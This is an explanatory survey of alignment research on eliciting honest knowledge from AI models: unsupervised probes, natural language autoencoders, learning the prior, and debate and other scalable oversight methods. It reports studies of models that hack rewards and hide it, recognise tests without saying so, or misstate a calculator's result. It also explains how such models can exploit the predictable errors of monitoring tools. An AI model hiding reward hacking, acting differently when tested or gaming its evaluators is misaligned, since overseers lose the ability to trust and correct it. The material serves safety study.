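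Contrast-consistent search should struggle when every claim in the training set is correct, because every "Yes" version is then true and every "No" version is false. Subtracting each group's average therefore removes the difference between true and false along with the difference between the two words. As expected, the method did much worse when Canavan and colleagues trained it only on correct mathematical solutions. The same reasoning applies to incorrect solutions, but the method did as well as usual, or better, when they trained it only on those, and they had no explanation for this.

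They also tested the methods on sequences of ten computer commands, some of which secretly downloaded and ran a malicious program. A method's score is the chance that it rates a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When 99% or all of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe, which doesn't use the unbalanced data, scored above 0.75. It scored 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. It is surprising that a probe trained on comparisons between numbers can detect malicious commands, but developers couldn't have known in advance which model it would work on.

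Some questions have no correct answer, or none that the model can work out. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematical solutions with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give extreme scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the opinions. To measure this, they calculated

relative confidence = ½ × variance of the mathematics scores / variance of all the scores

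with both kinds of claim counted equally. If the two kinds have the same average score, but the mathematics scores have a variance of 9 and the opinion scores a variance of 1, the total variance is 5 and the relative confidence is 90%. If the scores for mathematics and opinions are spread in exactly the same way, it is 50%.

Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, including some that were good at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Most were therefore about as confident about political opinions as about arithmetic. Contrast-consistent search failed differently, by separating the mathematics from the politics. The mixture was artificial, but someone using these methods to answer hard research questions would still get confident verdicts on questions that the model can't answer.

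Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they trained a probe on labelled easy cases and unlabelled hard cases together, hoping the easy cases would rule out irrelevant concepts. Second, they combined up to 256 probes, hoping at least some had found the right concept. Both remedies helped in some tests, but neither was reliable.

### Why failures can go unnoticed

The researchers could see these failures because they had kept the correct labels for testing. They even used correct labels to interpret the unsupervised probes. Swapping p₊ and p₋ does not change the loss in contrast-consistent search, so a probe can separate true claims from false ones without indicating which group is true. The researchers chose whichever reading scored better against the correct labels.

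Developers would have no such labels for a task that nobody can judge. Suppose they want to find AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. If their method has found the concept "would look illegal to a lawyer" instead of "illegal", it will still produce a confident list with no contradictions, and may produce the same list on every run. Developers could use a few clear cases to work out which end of the scale means "illegal", but not to detect that the method has found the wrong concept, because both concepts give the same answers on those cases. Canavan and colleagues warn that the developers might discover the fault only when it causes a catastrophe.

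They recommend testing new methods on data with the same difficulties as the intended use. This is better than relying on standard benchmarks, but someone has to guess which rival concepts the real task contains, and the tests won't include any that people don't know about.

### Translating internal activity into text

Researchers might avoid some of this guesswork if they could read what a model is representing instead of searching for one concept at a time. *Activation oracles* are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Their training needs questions with known answers, so developers again have to hope that the skill carries over to questions nobody can check. They can also be unreliable. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that rewording a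 question changed the oracles' scores by up to 10 points.

A *natural language autoencoder*, the tool that paper introduces, needs no known answers. One copy of the model receives a set of activations and writes a short description of them. A second copy reads only the description and tries to reproduce the original activations. Training rewards both for a close match, which the researchers measure as

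1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activations)

A perfect match scores 1, and the tools for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

The descriptions have led to discoveries that researchers then confirmed by other means. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a summary for general readers, mentions an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian long before the model wrote any. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples in the data.

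Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the tool on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate, and to hide that it was doing so. The test is informative because the researchers knew what the model was hiding. With the new tool, AI agents investigating the model could find the underlying cause of its behaviour even without access to its training data, which they could not reliably do with earlier tools.

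They had no such answer key when they looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test without mentioning it. On 10 of 16 standard tests, the descriptions indicated that the model recognised the test in more than 5% of transcripts, and on 7 of those 10 it never said so in writing. The figure for ordinary coding sessions was 4%. Rewriting the tests to be more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged, as one would expect if the tool was detecting something real. But on one test the tool found less awareness than the model had openly expressed. The researchers therefore recommend using the figures only to compare situations, not to estimate what the model believes.

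Individual statements in the descriptions are often wrong. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for the Claude Opus 4.6 tool, 64% of statements about a text's theme were accurate, but only 24% of statements about details were. A experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, is more worrying. Before the main training, the two copies practise on sample descriptions, normally written by Claude, because otherwise they produce gibberish. When the researchers told Claude to write false samples, the finished tool scored 0.68 for reconstruction, close to the normal tool's 0.70, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Even in the normal tool, the share of plausible statements fell from 21% to 7.6% during training.

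This may be because the second copy relies mostly on the part of the description about the latest word, which is usually right, or because it learns to decode a regular pattern in the false statements. Either way, a close reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the description is true, just as consistency doesn't guarantee that labels are true. Anthropic's tools for larger models are far more accurate, so the experiment may exaggerate the problem with those tools.

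Such tools are becoming more important because models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December), Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at reasoning this way than earlier Claude models. People may catch fewer problems by reading what models write, and Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, test and use methods that inspect activations directly. Lindsey also explains why Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, now concentrates on work that can improve safety within 18 months.

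### Whether internal access escapes the impossibility result

The theorem that developers can't be certain of getting an honest system applies to training that depends only on behaviour, not to training that also uses a model's internal states. Friedl and colleagues list feedback from interpretability methods as future work and don't claim that it would succeed.

Giving a system access to internal states changes little by itself. The reporter in the vault example reads the predictor's internal computation, but it can still become a human simulator because the developers judge only its answers. A probe trained on easy, correctly labelled cases has the same weakness. Developers also need evidence about how the system reached its answer. If they could trace whether an answer came from the predictor's record of the diamond or from a prediction of what a viewer would conclude, they could reject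 the simulator without knowing where the diamond is.

Researchers can already trace what a model knows in simple cases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 as if the calculator had agreed. By tracing the influence of the model's internal features, the researchers found that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that more than on the calculator's result. The researchers knew both numbers and could recognise them in the activations. Where a model's concepts don't match human ones, there may be nothing recognisable to trace.

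Training on such readings creates another problem. Once a tool's output affects the reward, the tool is part of the evaluator, and the model can learn to exploit its predictable mistakes. Rewarding the model whenever the tool classifies an answer as honest would reinforce any change in the activations that produces this classification, whether or not the answers become more honest. Developers can reduce this pressure by using the tool only to check the finished model. But if they keep training new models until one passes, they may select a model that the tool misclassifies.

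## Having people judge assumptions instead of answers

People use tools that translate activations into text to find a model's knowledge after training has stored it in billions of numbers. In 2020 Christiano proposed *learning the prior*, in which the computer writes down what it learns during training, in a document that people can read and judge. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (Barnes, 2021) describes a simplified version based on Barnes's work with Christiano at OpenAI.

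A person's *prior* is what they find plausible before they see the data. A neural network's counterpart is its bias towards rules that training reaches easily. When several rules fit the examples equally well, this bias determines which one the network learns. Christiano wanted human judgement to determine this instead.

### Judging a body of assumptions

Suppose developers have billions of old forecasting questions with known outcomes, and want answers to new ones. If the old set were small, a person could study it and use its lessons to make the forecasts. If there were too many new questions, the person could answer some of them and a model could learn to imitate those answers. But nobody can study billions of cases, so in Christiano's proposal a computer searches for the lessons and puts them into a text, Z. Z might be a few pages of background facts, methods for extending trends and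 estimates of important quantities. It can also include uncertain estimates, such as that each infected person infects between two and three others.

People then make two kinds of judgement. They say how plausible Z is, and they say how likely an answer y is for a single case x if everything in Z is true. They never have to decide unaided whether a hard answer is right. The computer looks for the Z that maximises

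log Prior(Z) + sum of log P(y | x, Z) over the labelled cases

where both probabilities come from people. *Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022) derives this from Bayes' rule. The probability of Z after seeing the data is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it gives to each known answer, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The derivation assumes that, once someone accepts Z, one case tells them nothing more about another. This is why people can consider the cases one at a time.

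In this method, people have to use Z to predict the known answers, so a text that sounds good but doesn't help them predict gets a low score. Developers could more simply ask a network to explain its answers and penalise explanations that sound wrong, but those explanations might have nothing to do with how the network reached its answers.

### Where the distribution shift goes

The full procedure has five steps:

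1. People judge the plausibility of some candidate texts and what each one implies for single cases. Two models learn to predict these judgements.
2. The computer uses the two models to search for the Z with the highest total on the labelled data.
3. As the search reaches new kinds of text, people judge some of those too, and the developers retrain the models.
4. People receive the winning text, Z\*, and use it to label a random sample of the new cases.
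5. A final model learns to imitate those labels and then labels the remaining new cases.

Barnes suggests collecting people's plausibility judgements as comparisons between two texts or two answers, as developers do for a reward model.

In step 4, a person generalizes from the old cases to the new ones by applying Z\*. The final model trains on a random sample of the cases it will label, so there is no distribution shift. Step 3 avoids a distribution shift for the other two models in the same way. Developers can also check any of the final model's answers by asking a person to apply Z\* to that case.

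The final model is an evaluation simulator by design, since it predicts what a person would answer. Unlike in the vault example, this person has Z\*. If Z\* explained what each command does to the vault's machinery, the person could work out that a plan replaces the diamond with a fake, even though the camera would show nothing wrong.

Imitating people on a random sample limits the final model's average error rate, but it doesn't rule out rare disasters. Suppose a model gives a deliberately harmful answer once in 10,000 cases. It has a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 training cases without giving one, but a 63% chance of giving at least one in the next 10,000. *Notes on Learning the Prior* repeats a related warning from Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, that rewarding a system for generalising as people do doesn't guarantee that it will.

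### A husky on grass

Barnes illustrates the method with photographs of dogs. The labellers know what dogs are but can't tell the breeds apart. They have no reference books, but they do have a set of labelled photographs in which every husky happens to be standing on snow. The new photographs include huskies on grass.

Suppose two guides differ only in their entry for huskies. One describes a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, and the other describes a picture with a lot of white pixels in its lower half. There are 100 labelled photographs, no other breed appears on snow, and people using either guide give the correct label a probability of 95% each time. Both guides score 100 × ln 0.95, or −5.1, for fit. But people might give the first guide a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 and the second a prior of 1 in 1,000,000, because a breed is much more likely to be defined by how the dog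 looks than by the ground it stands on.

| Entry for "husky" | Log prior | Fit to the photographs | Total | Probability of "husky" for a husky on grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, fluffy, wolf-like dog | −6.9 | −5.1 | −12.0 | 95% |
| Many white pixels in the lower half | −13.8 | −5.1 | −18.9 | 5% |

The search chooses the guide that describes huskies as wolf-like dogs, and people who use it label the husky on grass correctly. What an ordinary network learns depends only on the fit to the data and the network's own tendencies, and snow may well be the easier pattern for it to learn.

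The data can still outweigh the human prior. If some of the dogs are half hidden, snow may be a slightly better clue in the old photographs. Suppose it lets people assign the correct label a probability of 97% instead of 95%. The snow rule then gains about 0.02 in log probability per photograph and overtakes the better description after about 330 photographs. A third guide could avoid this by describing the wolf-like dog and adding that the huskies in this collection were all photographed on snow. It would fit the old photographs at least as well, and people would know to ignore snow elsewhere. The method therefore needs a search good enough to find that guide.

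### Searching for Z and putting knowledge into words

Finding a good text is difficult because words can't be adjusted in tiny steps, as a network's parameters are during training. Christiano and Barnes suggest that people could write and revise candidate texts while a model learns to imitate their revisions. The search would then explore only the kinds of text that people might write.

Some knowledge may not fit into words at a reasonable length. Even dog breeds are easier to learn from pictures than from descriptions. Barnes imagines a blind labeller who has only a written guide and must calculate, pixel by pixel, where the edges in a photograph are. Sighted people don't need to do this because they already know how to see, but they have no comparable skill for protein folding.

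In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Barnes pointed out that Z could fit the data by simply telling people to copy the output of a big neural network. This would get the known answers right but bring back the original problem, because nobody knows what the network will do on new cases. To reject such a Z, people would have to find it implausible enough to outweigh its better fit, which can take an extreme prior. Suppose there are 10,000 labelled cases, and copying the network assigns 99% probability to each correct answer, while the best readable text assigns 95%. The network's advantage in log-likelihood is about 412, so people would have to consider the Z that copies it about 10^179 times less plausible than the readable text. A readable text therefore has a realistic chance only if it comes close to the network's accuracy.

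Barnes's alternative is to make Z a neural network with notes on what its parts do. Developers would adjust the network and the notes together, so that people find the combination plausible and make good predictions with it. The blind labeller could then rely on a part marked as a floppy-ear detector without calculating any edges. If the notes confused ear detectors with boat and aeroplane detectors, people using them would mislabel the dogs, and their predictions would fit the data less well.

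Some false notes still fit the data. Someone could mark a snow detector as a husky detector, and the detector would work perfectly on the old photographs. To catch the mistake, people would have to notice that this part of the network responds to white ground and gets no input from the parts for ears, fur and tails. That requires understanding the network's structure, which brings the proposal close to interpretability research. Barnes compares it to *microscope AI*, the researcher Chris Olah's idea that people could study a trained network for the knowledge it contains, then use that knowledge themselves instead of running the network.

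According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Christiano came to think that Z would need to resemble the structure of an ordinary trained network. If parts of that network have no short explanation in human terms, people can't judge whether they are plausible. Barnes acknowledged in the interview that nobody yet had a version that seemed likely to work, and described the central problem as finding a form for Z that is understandable to people and about as easy to optimise as a neural network.

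### Going beyond human forecasts

A person with a few pages of notes will often forecast less well than one who has practised on the old cases for years, and an ordinary network may beat both. To address this, Christiano proposed letting the notes, Z, grow to the size of a library. Two AI systems could debate what Z implies for a case, quoting short passages to a human judge who never reads the rest. *Notes on Learning the Prior* compares this to letting someone consult Wikipedia for a few hours before each answer. Their answers could go far beyond what they know unaided, but they would still be using human reasoning.

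This works better for applying Z than for judging its plausibility. A person can label one dog using only the passages about similar dogs, but to judge the whole library they need to know whether anything in it is false and how its claims bear on one another.

People's sense of what is plausible can also be wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists would have given the aether a high prior and relativity a low one. Enough data can correct this if the labelled cases include some where the two theories make different predictions. Otherwise, the choice between them depends on the human prior. A network's built-in tendencies could also be wrong, though, and people can at least debate and revise their own assumptions.

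### Many claims that depend on one another

The prior for a long text is the probability that all its claims are true together. For a text with 1,000 independent claims, each 99% likely, that probability is about 1 in 23,000. Such small probabilities are manageable because the search only compares texts. The harder problem is that real claims aren't independent. *Learning the smooth prior* (Irving, Shah and Hubinger, 2022) discusses this problem, mostly through notes that Geoffrey Irving wrote in 2021.

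One of their examples has four statements that describe a husky, in slightly different words, as a large fluffy dog that resembles or is related to a wolf. A fifth statement is that tomatoes are usually red. Suppose each is 90% likely to be true. The four about huskies are nearly the same claim, so the chance that all four are true is also about 90%. Adding the one about tomatoes lowers it to about 81%. Treating all five as independent would give 59%.

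Such errors can change which text wins. In the husky example, the better guide was ahead by 6.9. If it contained 66 slightly different restatements of its description, and people wrongly treated each as a separate claim with a 90% probability, its log prior would fall by 7.0 and the snow rule would win.

Sorting the claims into separate topics doesn't solve this. Z would probably be a model that can produce statements on request, and such models can often move from one sentence to another through many small changes, for example from a sentence about huskies to one about tomatoes. Each sentence in the chain would be closely related to its neighbours but almost independent of distant ones, so there would be no clear place to divide the topics.

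People handle this in ordinary life by considering a few statements at a time. Irving therefore asks whether the probability of the whole text could be worked out from the probabilities of small groups of statements, which he calls the *n-way assumption*. *Notes on Learning the Prior* shows with a four-sided die that pairs aren't always enough. Compare these two sets of claims about one roll:

| Claims about the roll | Chance that any given pair is true | Chance that all three are true |
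|---|---|---|
| "1 or 2", "1 or 3", "1 or 4" | 25% | 25% |
| "1 or 2", "1 or 3", "2 or 3" | 25% | 0% |

Someone who saw only the pairs couldn't distinguish the two sets. A dishonest debater could cite the pairs to support a text whose claims can't all be true. Similar examples exist for larger groups, so considering three or ten statements at a time doesn't remove the problem.

Shah replied that ordinary debate might be enough. Suppose one debater puts the probability of Z at 10^−30 and another at 10^−24. They split the text in half and agree that the first half has probability 10^−13, but they put the probability of the second half given the first at 10^−17 and 10^−11 respectively. They keep splitting until they disagree about a single sentence, which a person can judge.

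Irving objected that the person must judge this sentence given everything else in Z, which they can't read. The method works if only one or two other statements matter, but that is the n-way assumption again. Shah thought debaters could quote from the rest of Z as they would from any large source, so if debate failed here, it would also fail in general. Irving disagreed, because people may be able to judge debates on some questions but not others. Neither had worked out what these debates would look like.

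Another danger is inconsistency between conversations. Suppose 100 assumptions exclude one another, and a system gives a probability of 10% to whichever one a person asks about. Each figure sounds reasonable, but they add up to 1,000%. Irving calls this lying "via normalization", because the probabilities of all the alternatives should add up to 100%. A debate about one assumption might never reveal the inconsistency. Learning the prior could reveal it if the method included a way to sample assumptions from across Z and check the total, but Irving had no procedure for this. Evan Hubinger suggested letting debaters cite what the same system would have said about other questions. That helps when two answers conflict, but not when the inconsistency involves too many answers to show a person.

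Irving was not sure that learning the prior would work, but he thought an approximate n-way assumption might be safe if researchers understood how it fails and left a large enough margin for error. For some computer calculations, for example, mathematicians can prove that no input, however cleverly chosen, will make the rounding error exceed a known limit. Nobody has a similar proof for human judgements of plausibility.

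### Experiments up to 2026

No published experiment appears to have tried the full scheme, but the formula has worked in research on how people learn. In *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, Ellis (2023) had a language model propose rules in plain words, then weighted each rule by how well it fitted the examples and by a prior estimated from human data. The system could predict people's judgements on number problems, among others. It was built to reproduce human learning, not to help people with questions they can't answer.

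The closest safety experiment is in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026). Biddulph and Carroll improved the written instructions given to a Qwen model and left its parameters unchanged. A stronger language model read the Qwen model's answers and rewards, rewrote the instructions, and kept a new version if it earned more reward on the same tasks. In June 2026 a reader of the announcement, *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (2026), commented that the work was similar to imitative generalisation and that they knew of no experiments on imitative generalisation itself.

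Biddulph and Carroll deliberately used flawed rewards. In one test, half of the multiple-choice questions contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the model earned its reward by following it. In another, simulated users asked whether a delusional idea was true. The model earned its reward by agreeing with users who trusted AI uncritically and giving sensible answers to sceptical ones. In the third, the model had to write a chain of words and list the chain's weaknesses, but an automated grader tended to give lower scores to answers that admitted any.

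Instructions that led the model to exploit these flaws often described the trick openly. One set of instructions, for example, told it to look for signs of "blind trust" in a user's history and then validate the user's suspicion. Models that learned through reinforcement learning to exploit the same flaws mentioned the trick less consistently in their written reasoning. When Biddulph and Carroll removed the unwanted passages from the instructions, the model exploited the flaws less, earning less of the flawed reward and more of a reward that measured what they wanted.

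This supports the idea that reading one document can reveal a bad rule before it affects thousands of answers. The search problem also looks less severe than it did in 2021, because language models can now revise a text in response to its results. Reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many runs of the Qwen model to finish training as this kind of revision did.

The experiment leaves out the part of the scheme that depends most on people. The search chose instructions by reward alone, with no human prior to count against implausible ones. Another language model then edited the instructions. It was told which trick to remove, but sometimes left passages that encouraged the trick indirectly. A person looking for an unknown fault in a longer text would have a harder job. The flaws were also simple and easy for people to recognise, so the tests don't show whether people can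 judge assumptions about matters they don't understand.

In two of the three tests, no set of instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. Biddulph and Carroll sometimes narrowed the gap by showing the stronger model answers from a Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning, so that it could put some of what the Qwen model had learned into words. They suspect that some strategies are inherently hard to express in language, and expect developers to need both written instructions and trained parameters. People could inspect the written part, but the part left in the parameters would still depend on how the network generalises.

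## Breaking a task into parts that people can judge

A written set of assumptions can help people answer questions they otherwise could not, but someone still has to judge the text, which may be long enough to fill a library. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods that help evaluators soundly judge work that they could not judge unaided. Most of these methods divide a task that people would misjudge into smaller ones that they can judge. If that works, the labels on the hard cases will also be correct, so even an evaluation simulator will answer those cases correctly.

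### Amplification

Take a hundred-page design document and the question of what its largest risks are. A person who can't absorb the whole document could ask assistants about each chapter and then decide which of their answers matter most. In *iterated amplification*, which Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, the assistants are copies of the model being trained. Each round has three steps:

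1. A person receives a question and puts smaller questions to copies of the current model.
2. The person combines the copies' answers into an answer to the original question.
3. The model trains to give that combined answer directly.

At first the copies' answers are useless, so the person can answer only questions easy enough to handle alone. The model learns to imitate those answers. With its help, the person can answer slightly harder questions, and the model learns to answer those next. Meanwhile, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, so people have to handle only a sample of the questions.

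The person decides which smaller questions to ask and what follows from the answers, but never directly judges whether the final answer is right. The final answer is right only if the question splits into parts the model has already learned to answer and small mistakes don't build up. If an answer depends on 64 parts, and each is independently right 99% of the time, all 64 are right only about 53% of the time.

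Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a 64-point network. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while the other model needed tens of millions of examples. But a hand-written program split the questions in place of a person, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can split real problems this way.

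### Recursive reward modelling

People can also keep judging finished work, as they do when they train an ordinary reward model, but with AI assistants to help them. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* calls this *recursive reward modelling* and gives the example of an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every training signal would take a person far too long, so other agents could summarise the plot, describe how the characters develop and check the grammar, and the person would rate the novel using their reports. Developers train these assistants with reward modelling too, on tasks narrow enough for people to judge. Once the novel-writing agent is good enough, it can help people judge an agent with a still harder task.

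The person judges the whole novel from the helpers' reports, so those reports must cover everything that matters. If no helper checks whether the ending makes sense, the novelist can earn a high rating with an ending that doesn't, and training may change that part of the book in any way. One agent could list things to check and another could look for omissions, though both might overlook the same thing.

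Helpers' mistakes may also grow from one level to the next. If a summariser tends to leave out plot holes, the novelist learns that it won't be penalised for them, and it may later approve them in other agents' work. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* leaves open whether developers can keep such errors small, for example by training some agents to look for them.

### Debate and the disputed step

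In a debate, two AI agents argue for different answers, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One agent's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. One agent suggests Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first agent points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each agent looks for the single objection most likely to win instead of listing everything relevant, so the judge follows one line of argument out of many.

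This could save a lot of work on long arguments. Suppose an AI system writes a 1,024-step report concluding that an old bridge can carry 40-tonne lorries. Every step is sound except number 713, which gives the strength of the steel as 355 megapascals when it is really 275. A reviewer who checks 100 steps at random has about a 10% chance of finding the mistake.

In a debate, the agent defending the report first states what the report has established by step 512. The critic accepts this and disputes the second half. The defender then states the result at step 768, and the critic says this result is already wrong, which leaves steps 513 to 768. Each round halves the number of disputed steps, so after ten rounds only step 713 is left. The judge compares one number with the steel maker's certificate and sees that the report is wrong.

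The judge has ruled on only one step, but the defender loses the whole debate, and training makes reports like this one less likely. If the critic had disputed a sound step, the critic would have lost. The verdict on one step is therefore fair to the whole report if the critic can tell in every round which half contains the mistake and the judge can recognise the mistake at the end. The certificate must also be genuine. Irving and colleagues note that nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin is never revealed.

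In "AI safety via debate", Irving, Christiano and Amodei base their hope on the claim that, in a debate, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they accept that only experiments can show where this is true. Their experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each picture and identified 59.4% of the digits correctly. Its accuracy rose to 88.9% when two agents arguing for different digits chose the pixels. The agents could choose misleading pixels but could not lie about what a pixel showed.

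In theory, debate lets a judge settle far harder questions than the judge could check alone. Irving and colleagues prove that a judge limited to quick calculations can use debate to settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is finding perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which can take unlimited computing power.

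### Debate, one-sided advice and answers judged alone

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether a critic helps a weaker AI judge recognise wrong answers from a stronger model. One model, the proposer, solved a problem. A critic then said whether it agreed with the solution and why, and both could argue further. After seeing the problem and the whole exchange, the judge decided whether the solution was correct. For comparison, Elasky and colleagues gave judges the solution with only the proposer's defence (*consultancy*) or the solution alone. They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles about patterns in coloured grids, all with known answers.

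They scored the judges by *macro-F1*, the average of two scores, one for recognising correct solutions and one for recognising incorrect ones. Each score is

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

If three quarters of the solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything is right 75% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.43, because it never recognises an incorrect one. These are the results for programming problems solved by Qwen3.5-122B:

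| What the judge saw | Judge: Qwen3.5-35B | Judge: Qwen3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Solution alone | 0.661 | 0.801 |
| Solution and the proposer's defence | 0.692 | 0.805 |
| Solution and the critic's opening verdict | 0.846 | 0.847 |
| Full debate | 0.833 | 0.837 |

One-sided advice barely helped the smaller judge, but the critic helped it a lot. Adding a second adviser to solve the problem independently and defend the resulting solution made no clear difference. The comparison may somewhat overstate debate's advantage, because simpler instructions to the smaller judge raised its score with one-sided advice and cut debate's lead from 14 points to about 7. The larger judge was the same model as the critic and could find most of the faults without help.

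Debate also beat one-sided advice by 14 and 16 points in two pairings of Gemini and Claude models on the grid puzzles. In all three successful pairings, the judges approved fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. But debate made no clear difference in two other pairings on programming problems, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also checked less for themselves when they had a critic. When one of them, gpt-oss-20B, reached a correct verdict, it had worked through the solution itself in 67–82% of the cases reviewed without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one.

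These results are better evidence for asking for a second opinion than for using debate to narrow a dispute. Rebuttals added nothing, so the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the successful pairings, the judges' final accuracy was within three points of the critic's. That is useful as long as the critic's message matches its own assessment, which this setup allowed. Elasky and colleagues didn't train any models on the verdicts, and a critic trained to win might learn to raise objections that judges accept too easily.

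In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged AI debates about detective stories. Devices such as jargon and extra length moved their verdicts 8.6 points towards the side using them, whether or not that side was right. The study included only debates in which the device had swayed at least one AI judge, so the average effect in ordinary debates may be smaller.

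### Experts who can only rule answers out

Sometimes no judge understands the whole task, even with a critic's help, but many people each understand a part. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* divides the judging among these people instead of dividing the task. For example, in a set of medical cases, each disease might belong to one of four fields, with one specialist per field. For each case, the developers choose a specialist at random and ask whether the disease is in that specialist's field. A "yes" identifies the correct field, while a "no" rules out one of the four.

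The developers want to know how often an AI system names the right field. They take the cases where a specialist ruled out an option and count how often the system avoided that option. If this share is q and there are K options, the estimate is

accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

Suppose the system is right in 70% of cases. When it is right, it never names the field that a specialist has correctly ruled out. When it is wrong, it names one of the three wrong fields, and the specialist is equally likely to have ruled out any of the three. The specialists therefore catch a third of its mistakes, which is 10% of all cases. The developers observe q = 90%, and the formula gives 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7, the true accuracy. This depends on choosing specialists at random. If a hospital sent the heart specialist only cases that looked like heart disease, the share of mistakes caught would no longer be a third.

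The developers need more cases because most mistakes stay hidden. They need 1 + (K − 2) / accuracy rulings to match the precision of one correct answer, where K is the number of options and accuracy is the share of cases the system gets right. That is about 3.9 rulings in the medical example, and 71 for a system that chooses among 16 options and is right 20% of the time.

The experiments showed the same pattern. On summaries of medical papers, the estimate of a model's accuracy was 70.4% using correct answers and 68.8% using rulings alone. On a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, the estimates were 19.4% and 10.8%, and the second had a standard error of about 16 points. The researchers also used the rulings to guide an automatic search for better ways of organising AI agents. The resulting systems did better than hand-designed ones on three benchmarks.

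However, no specialists took part in these experiments. The researchers generated the rulings from the known answers, so the rulings were always right, whereas real specialists make mistakes. If each of the four failed to recognise 10% of the diseases in their own field, the estimate for the system with 70% accuracy would fall to about 64%, assuming the specialists' mistakes were unrelated to the system's. The method also needs a list of options that includes the right one. Because it estimates only how often a system is right, a patient can't use it to check a particular diagnosis.

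### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates they ran between people about physics problems, with judges who knew little physics. They found ways to counter several dishonest tactics. For example, a debater might use a vague word and settle on a convenient meaning later, so the opponent could ask one of the debater's teammates, who hadn't seen the rest of the debate, what the word meant. But they found no remedy for *obfuscated arguments*. The critic in the bridge debate knew where the mistake was, whereas an obfuscated argument contains a fatal error that neither debater can locate.

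Such an argument is simple to construct in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true and makes two claims, "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of them is false. If A is true, the false claim is "if A, then F", and otherwise it is A. If neither debater knows whether A is true, neither knows which claim to attack. The debater can split both claims again in the same way, which gives four claims, one of them false. Ten rounds of splitting give 1,024 claims.

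Suppose someone had written the bridge report by this recipe. The critic may be certain that the bridge is too weak, because it has learned from thousands of similar bridges, but it can only guess which half of the report contains the false step. It has to guess correctly ten times in a row, so it wins about one debate in 1,024, and the defender wins the rest with a false conclusion.

The judge can't reject every long argument that the critic doubts only in general terms, because a dishonest critic can say of a sound report that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the judge would then see almost the same debate. In one honest argument about physics, the debaters' probabilities for the claims they reached differed by at most about 4 percentage points (100% against 96%). Judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest side, which is probably too much to ask.

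An honest debater might reply that a competent critic would find any mistake in its kind of argument. Sometimes this is easy to show. Suppose someone claims that a large number is prime because it has no factor below some value and none above it. A computer can quickly establish that the number is not prime, but there is no known fast way to find its factors, so the opponent won't know which of the two claims is false. The opponent can still explain that finding factors is much harder than checking the proof behind the quick test. In physics, however, the reason for distrusting an argument may be only an experienced person's sense that it approaches the problem awkwardly, which is difficult to justify to a layperson.

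Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust a debate about an argument only if the argument is small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. They think the same problem may limit amplification. If a person splits a question into parts that the model can't answer, the combined answer may be wrong even though no single part looks suspicious.

### Letting the critic give probabilities

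*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces debates that an honest agent can win with a manageable amount of computing, even if its opponent uses exponentially more. However, the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge, so they lose the advantage of examining only a small part of it.

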